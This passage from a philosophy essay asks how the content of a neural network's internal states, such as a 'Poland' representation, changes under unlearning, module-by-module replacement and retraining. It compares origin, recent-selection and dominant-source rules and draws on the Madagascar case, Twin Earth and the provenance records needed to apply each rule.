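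The calculation from the discussion of unlearning shows how the dilemma applies to networks. Lowering the single number $b$ stopped a later component from responding to the state $h$. If a deployment function requires an actual contribution, $h$ loses its function when $b$ falls and regains it when $b$ returns to its old value. Damage to the component itself is a bigger problem for the theory. A module that has broken down and supplies "Lima" for every country no longer contributes anything by supplying capitals. On a strict reading of the definition, it has lost that function, so it isn't malfunctioning. Occasional errors don't raise this problem, because the module still contributes most of the time.

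The simplest answer is to accept that content can change so easily, though Hundertmark considers this the least promising answer for minds. It may be easier to accept for networks, since few people have strong intuitions about what a layer represents. But researchers who study unlearning want to distinguish a network that has lost a fact from one in which a small change hides it. If the hidden state loses its content as soon as nothing uses it, they can still say that the two networks differ in information, but not that they differ in content.

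Williams could instead say that a component keeps its function if it would contribute in a network that was otherwise working normally. A company could define what is normal by choosing a reference version, such as the one it released. The later component with its original $b$ would then be normal, and the state would keep its function after $b$ changed. This makes function depend on a past choice, but that choice is part of the network's design history, not its training history. Williams could accept this, because he claims only that deployment functions don't depend on facts about training. However, a fault in the released version would count as normal, and a company that replaced many parts would have to keep deciding whether to update the reference version.

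Hundertmark thinks the most promising answer is to assign functions to types of component instead of individual ones, as Piccinini does. A heart that can't pump may still have the function of pumping because other hearts of its type can pump. If a company runs a thousand copies of a network and one has a damaged module, that module malfunctions because the corresponding modules in the other copies still perform its function. But the theory needs a criterion for what makes the damaged module one of that type. If the criterion is that engineers copied it from the same original, content depends on lineage again. If the criterion is that its weights or activations are similar to the others', the theory must also specify how similar they have to be and whether a rotated copy counts.

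## Which part of the history counts after many replacements

Tying a state's content to its lineage does little to determine that content if members of the lineage did different jobs at different times. Training may first have preserved the Poland state because it helped to predict encyclopedia text, then because raters liked the answers it led to, and later because it helped with a task that nobody had in mind when the network was new. A theory that relies on history needs a rule for which part of this history determines the content. Philosophers have met the same problem when explaining what names refer to and what organs are for.

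### Three rules for a mixed past

On the causal theory of names, a name refers to whatever somebody first gave it to, however many speakers have passed it on since. Each speaker only has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans objected that a name can come to refer to something else without anybody intending it. His example was "Madagascar", and Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells a simplified version of the story. Sailors used the name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo learned it from them and meant to use it as they did, but he came to believe that Madagascar was an island, and his readers took over both the name and the mistake. Mapmakers drew a large island off East Africa with that label, and around 1500 a Portuguese crew who came across a real one took it to be the island on their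 maps. Nobody meant to change the name's use, yet it now refers to the island. (The real history is messier. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, places the decisive change in the sixteenth century rather than the seventeenth.)

The causal theory suggests that a network's state keeps the content it had when selection first produced it, as long as the lineage is unbroken. The Madagascar case suggests that this origin rule is wrong, at least for names.

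Evans thought that causal theorists had traced names back to the wrong cause. According to *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, he held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, even if that information fits something else better. Suppose a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old people mistake him for the youth and call him Turnip. Younger people pick up the name, and eventually the old people die. If the old people said little about the youth, the name now refers to the hermit, because he is the source of most of what the younger people believe about "Turnip". If they told many stories about the youth, the name may still refer to the youth. Evans did not specify exactly how much information makes a source dominant.

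For organs, philosophers usually count only recent selection. On this "modern history" theory, a kiwi's wings are no longer for flying. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) explains why philosophers adopted it. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and bones because they stored phosphates. Neander's and Millikan's definitions of function set no limit on how long ago the selection took place, so they could give a trait a function that biologists wouldn't recognise. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed that an item has the function of doing $F$ if such items exist now partly because earlier members of its family recently succeeded under selection by doing $F$. Shea calls his version a "very modern history" theory, because what one individual has recently learned can be enough to establish a function. His version suits networks better, since a company can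 train the same network for several purposes within a few weeks.

### Slow switching

Thought experiments about people suggest that new circumstances can change what a thought is about, but only after some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a case that Tyler Burge introduced in 1988 and Paul Boghossian developed in 1989. Secret agents move a sleeping man called Oscar to Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ rather than H₂O. He doesn't notice the change. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, so he is wrong when he calls the liquid in his glass water. But he keeps using the word around XYZ and with people who have only ever talked about XYZ, and over time it comes to refer to XYZ.

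Notes from the University of Notre Dame quote Burge's remark that Oscar "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts". A retrained network might be in the same position. It could still output that "Poland" means what it always meant, but this would be no evidence that the state's content had stayed the same.

Philosophers disagree about which concepts Oscar ends up with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the usual interpretation is that a concept of XYZ replaces his concept of water. Others, including Burge, think he gains a second concept and keeps the first. In Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Oscar has both concepts without realizing it. He uses the old one when he remembers life on Earth and the new one when he thinks about his current surroundings. He might instead have a single concept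 that covers both liquids, or it might be indeterminate which concept he is using.

Jane Heal suggests that such a switch is complete once samples from Twin Earth set the standard for what else Oscar calls water. In the first few days, he would still explain what he means by "water" with examples from both planets, such as the liquid in this glass and the ice he skated on last winter. Sanford Goldberg would interpret Oscar by his present surroundings unless there is a reason not to, such as that he has only just arrived or means to describe a particular event on Earth.

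The origin rule implies that Oscar never switches, a conclusion that few people who discuss the case accept. The other two rules allow a gradual switch. Heal's suggestion is closer to the dominant-source rule, because it depends on which samples supply Oscar's standard rather than on what has recently rewarded his use of the word.

### Ten modules and ten tasks

The three rules can give different answers about the same network. Suppose a network originally trained on geography and history has ten modules that together produce and use the Poland state, and each stores a tenth of the facts the network has learned about Poland. Engineers then replace the ten modules one at a time. Each new module first learns to imitate how the old one produces or responds to the Poland pattern. It then trains on a new task while the other nine stay frozen, and this training replaces the facts stored in it.

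The first three tasks, which are naming rivers, dating treaties and listing provinces, are about Poland the country. The other seven, which include predicting scores and naming goalkeepers, are about its national football team, which sportswriters also call "Poland". The pattern of activations never changes, and the text "Germany attacked Poland in 1939" produces it both before stage 1 and after stage 10. The pattern is accurate here if it stands for the country, but mistaken if it stands for the team.

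Here, "recent" in the recent-selection rule means the last three tasks, and a source is "dominant" under the dominant-source rule if it supplied the facts in more than half of the modules.

| After stage | Origin rule | Recent-selection rule | Dominant-source rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | country | country | country |
| 4 and 5 | country | country and team | country |
| 6 and 7 | country | team | country |
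| 8 | country | team | tie, 5 modules each |
| 9 and 10 | country | team | team |

Under the origin rule, the content never changes, but only because each new module imitates the old one and so continues its lineage. If engineers started every module from random weights and trained it only on its task, the lineage would arguably break. Suppose they replaced the module that produces the pattern at stage 7. Selection for football would then have first produced the present state at that stage, so the origin rule would put the change there.

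Under the recent-selection rule, the state gains a function concerning the team at stage 4 and loses its function concerning the country at stage 6, so it has both in between. Shea accepts that functions from different sources can conflict. For example, a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a new function through learning, although the habit does not help it survive.

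This verdict assumes that training selects for the way the whole network uses the state. At each stage, however, nine of the ten modules are frozen, so training couldn't have changed them even if they had been useless. Schwartz raises the same difficulty for organs. Natural selection needs inherited variation that affects survival or reproduction, and important traits may have very little of it, partly because selection favours genetic arrangements that protect them from mutations. Selection may also maintain a trait for an effect other than its supposed function. If birds with worse feathers die of cold before they ever try to fly, selection has maintained the better feathers for warmth, not flight. Biologists rarely know enough to rule this out, so on Godfrey-Smith's definition they could rarely be sure what an organ is for. Godfrey-Smith accepts the risk, while Paul Griffiths reduces it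 by also counting selection that would have occurred if mutations had appeared at the expected rate.

On Schwartz's own proposal, a trait has the function of doing $F$ if selection favoured it for doing $F$ at some time, perhaps long ago, and it has recently contributed to survival and reproduction by doing $F$. For a network, we can replace survival and reproduction with success at its tasks. An original module that is still in place after stage 8 was selected in training for its work on the country, but recently it has helped only with football. It has therefore lost its old function without gaining a new one, since nothing ever selected it for football. Describing its function more broadly, for example as recognising texts that mention "Poland", avoids this result, but that description fits the country and the team equally well. As with LoRA, freezing matters less on Shea's theory, because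 each new module could have counteracted the frozen ones if they had been unhelpful.

Under the dominant-source rule, the content changes at stage 9, when six of the ten modules contain facts about the team. This depends on counting modules equally and assuming that task training wipes out the old facts. If each new module had also learned the facts in the module it replaced, most of the information might still come from the country after stage 10, and the content would not have changed. This is like the version of Evans's story in which the old people say a great deal about the youth.

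One could combine the old and new uses by weighting them. The philosopher Michael Devitt proposes something similar for names: speakers who use "Madagascar" because of thoughts about the island push against its established reference, and with enough of them the reference shifts. Michaelson objects that this requires a voting scheme with arbitrary weights. The ten-stage case shows how much the weights matter. Give the original training three votes and each later task one, and let every vote shrink by a factor $d$ at each further stage. After stage $t$, the country and the team have

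$$V_{\text{country}} = 3d^{\,t} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} d^{\,t-i}, \qquad V_{\text{team}} = \sum_{i=4}^{t} d^{\,t-i}$$

votes. If votes never shrink ($d = 1$), the team wins only at stage 10, by seven votes to six. If they halve at every stage ($d = 0.5$), it wins at stage 5. Nothing in the network determines which value of $d$ is right.

Michaelson instead lets later events determine what an earlier one was. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" became the first instance of scat singing only because other singers followed. Similarly, whether the Portuguese crew made a mistake or started a new practice depends on whether their use of "Madagascar" caught on. On this view, the Poland state began to stand for the team at stage 4, because six more football tasks followed. If the engineers had returned to geography at stage 5, stage 4 would have been a passing deviation. Michaelson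 prefers to say that a single use during the transition can belong to both the old practice and the new one, so what it refers to depends on which practice we consider. Michaelson's approach avoids the voting, but an engineer at stage 4 couldn't know what the state represents, even with complete records up to then.

The rules differ partly because we use content to answer different questions. To explain why the network now succeeds at predicting scores, its recent training is more relevant than geography training from ten stages earlier, but the source of its stored facts is more relevant if we want to know what they are about. The origin rule is harder to justify for this network because it implies that, after stage 10, the state is inaccurate whenever the network correctly processes a text about the football team, even though training has rewarded this seven times in a row.

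### If no single step changes the content

A sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap, moves from small steps to a large conclusion. Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so apparently one can remove every grain and still have one. Let $C_t$ be the content of the Poland state after stage $t$. If no single replacement changes the content, then

$$C_0 = C_1 = C_2 = \dots = C_{10},$$

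and the state stands for the same thing at the end as at the beginning. The reasoning is valid because identity is transitive. One must either accept the conclusion, as a defender of the origin rule does, or say that some replacement changed the content.

The amount of the network a replacement alters is a poor guide to whether it changes the content. Each replacement alters only a tenth of the modules, and stage 4 altered no more than stage 3, yet stage 4 was the first to reward a different use of the state. An engineer could also replace all ten modules with exact copies in a single afternoon without changing the content under any of the three rules.

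The argument is harder to reject if the tasks change gradually too. Suppose there are ten thousand small rounds of training, and the share of football in the data rises by a hundredth of a percentage point each time. No round then seems different enough from the others to be the one that changed the content. The usual reply is that "stands for the country" is vague, like "heap". Some philosophers hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. Others hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that a claim using it is true only if it would be true under all of them.

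This second view works well for the recent-selection rule. In the ten-stage case, if "recent" covers the last $w$ tasks, the state loses its function concerning the country at stage $w + 3$, which is stage 4 for $w = 1$, stage 6 for $w = 3$ and stage 10 for $w = 7$. If every value from 1 to 7 is an acceptable way to make "recent" precise, then it is true that the state loses this function at some stage, because that holds for each value, but it is not true of any particular stage that the function is lost there. The premise that no replacement changes the content is therefore false, even though we can't point to the replacement that does. As Michaelson says about names, anyone who thinks that practices can die out has to explain when they do, but being unable to give a date doesn't show that they last forever.

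Another reply is that content comes in degrees. After stage 8, half the modules contain facts about the country and half contain facts about the team, so one could say that the state represents each to degree 0.5. Each step then changes the content a little, and the changes add up. This view improves on the view that contents are merely more or less similar to one another, because both candidate contents keep definite conditions of accuracy. When the network reads that Germany attacked Poland in 1939, the state is accurate as a representation of the country and inaccurate as a representation of the team. But the degrees don't determine whether the state is simply right or wrong.

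Shea's theory suggests using degrees differently, to describe how much we explain by attributing a content. He notes that feedback can stabilise an outcome strongly or weakly, and that a system can produce an outcome more or less robustly. Both affect how much the attribution explains, though he thinks even marginal cases involve genuine content. On this approach, the state can still stand for the country well into the football stages, while that fact explains less and less of what the network does. Eventually researchers would have no reason to mention it, whether or not it had become false. This seems the most useful reply in practice, because it doesn't require an exact boundary and researchers can investigate which successes each content still helps to explain.

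### Two networks with the same weights

If history determines content, two networks with identical weights may differ in what their states represent. Suppose the football network has gone through the ten stages, and another network, trained only on geography and history, has ended up with exactly the same weights by coincidence. Both enter the Poland state when given text about 1939. Under the recent-selection rule, that state is accurate in the geography network but mistaken in the football network.

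Coincidences like this won't happen in large networks, but engineers can easily produce identical weights with partly different pasts. They can add a LoRA update for football to frozen weights $W_0$ and later subtract it:

$$(W_0 + BA) - BA = W_0.$$

Apart from rounding errors, the network is as it was. It would be strange if its Poland state now stood for the football team merely because football was its most recent task. Godfrey-Smith's definition avoids this result, because past success counts only if it helps explain why the item exists now. The football training explains nothing about the weights that remain after its removal.

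Feedback that doesn't change the weights is harder to classify. In the earlier case, the raters' approval of the answer "Warsaw" may help explain why the answer persists. But if the network gives the same answer every time, the raters have no variation to select from. Griffiths could count the selection that would have occurred if other answers had appeared, but Godfrey-Smith's definition seems to exclude it. Two networks, one with this round of ratings and one without, might therefore differ in content under Griffiths's version of the recent-selection rule but not under Godfrey-Smith's.

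One objection is that differences in content that come only from history explain nothing about behaviour, because history affects a network's behaviour only through its weights. Two networks with the same weights produce the same next-token probabilities from the same input. The same further training would change them in the same way, and the same intervention on their states would have the same effects. The objection also applies to views other than teleosemantics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many other philosophers think that physical replicas can differ in content because of differences in their surroundings or in what they have learned. Burge's treatment of Oscar also implies that they can.

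The usual reply is that content explains why behaviour succeeds, not merely why it occurs. On Shea's account, a system's internal workings explain how it reliably achieves an outcome, while past stabilisation explains why it has workings suited to that outcome. He thinks no outcome counts as a success or a failure for a system with neither such a history nor a designer's purpose, such as the earlier machine that had never recharged.

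This doesn't fully answer the objection. The same things happen in both networks when they read about 1939, and history affects only whether we call it a success. A critic could say that the reply has given two names to one event. But we often classify things by their causes, and we don't consider this pointless. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. An identical burn from a lamp will hurt as much and heal as fast, but it has a different explanation, and a different precaution would have prevented it. Similarly, the true explanation of why a company has a network that responds to "Poland" as this one does is different for each of the two networks.

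History normally helps to predict errors too, as with the bicycle that someone used as a spinning wheel, but it doesn't in the case of the coincidence. The two networks will make exactly the same errors, so if their histories lead to different predictions, at least one prediction must be wrong. Historical content is therefore informative because such coincidences almost never happen. Someone who completely understood the weights and wanted only to predict the output could ignore the network's past. They would still need a standard for what counts as an error, which could come from the network's training or its present use.

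### The records each rule requires

The origin rule requires the longest records. Researchers would need the original training data and objective, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from around the time the state first appeared, and evidence that every later module copied the relevant properties of the one it replaced. If even one replacement were undocumented, they might not be able to tell whether the lineage continued.

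To apply the recent-selection rule, researchers need less of the network's history but more detail about it. They would have to know what the latest rounds of training rewarded, which weights were free to change, and whether the state contributed to success during those rounds. Checkpoints from before and after each round can show that a module stayed the same, but not whether training would have altered it if it had been unhelpful. Rerunning the training with the state disabled could provide evidence of this. Schwartz's version of the rule would also require records of what the network has done in recent use.

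The dominant-source rule depends on where the network's information came from. Applying it requires the training data, a way to trace what the network learned to particular documents, and a log of edits, since an edited fact may come from an engineer's list rather than a document.

A few developers publish much of this material. Pythia, a suite of models that Biderman and colleagues released in 2023, includes 154 checkpoints for each model and the exact order of the training data. Its models are small and have only been pre-trained, so they are suited to finding when a state first appeared, but not to following it through changes of task. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with data and checkpoints from successive stages of training, including those that turn a pre-trained model into a chat model. Researchers could use these to check whether a state persisted from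 one training objective to the next. The institute's OLMoTrace, also from 2025, finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. These matches show where the model could have learned something, but not which passage was responsible, so OLMoTrace provides only part of what the dominant-source rule requires.

When developers publish only the weights, researchers can sometimes recover part of the lineage. The 2025 paper on independence tests shows how to test statistically whether two models started from separate random weights or one descends from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, published by Kuditipudi and colleagues the same year, relies on language models' tendency to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The method needs a record of the order in which one model was trained on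 a set of documents. If a suspect model's probabilities for those documents follow that order, it probably derives from the first model.

Tests like these can support a claim of descent, which the origin rule needs, but they don't show what training rewarded. The open suites also don't track a network whose modules engineers replaced one after another. Applying all three rules to such a network would require its engineers to record, for each replacement, which module they replaced, what the new one imitated, which task and data they trained it on, and which other weights they froze.
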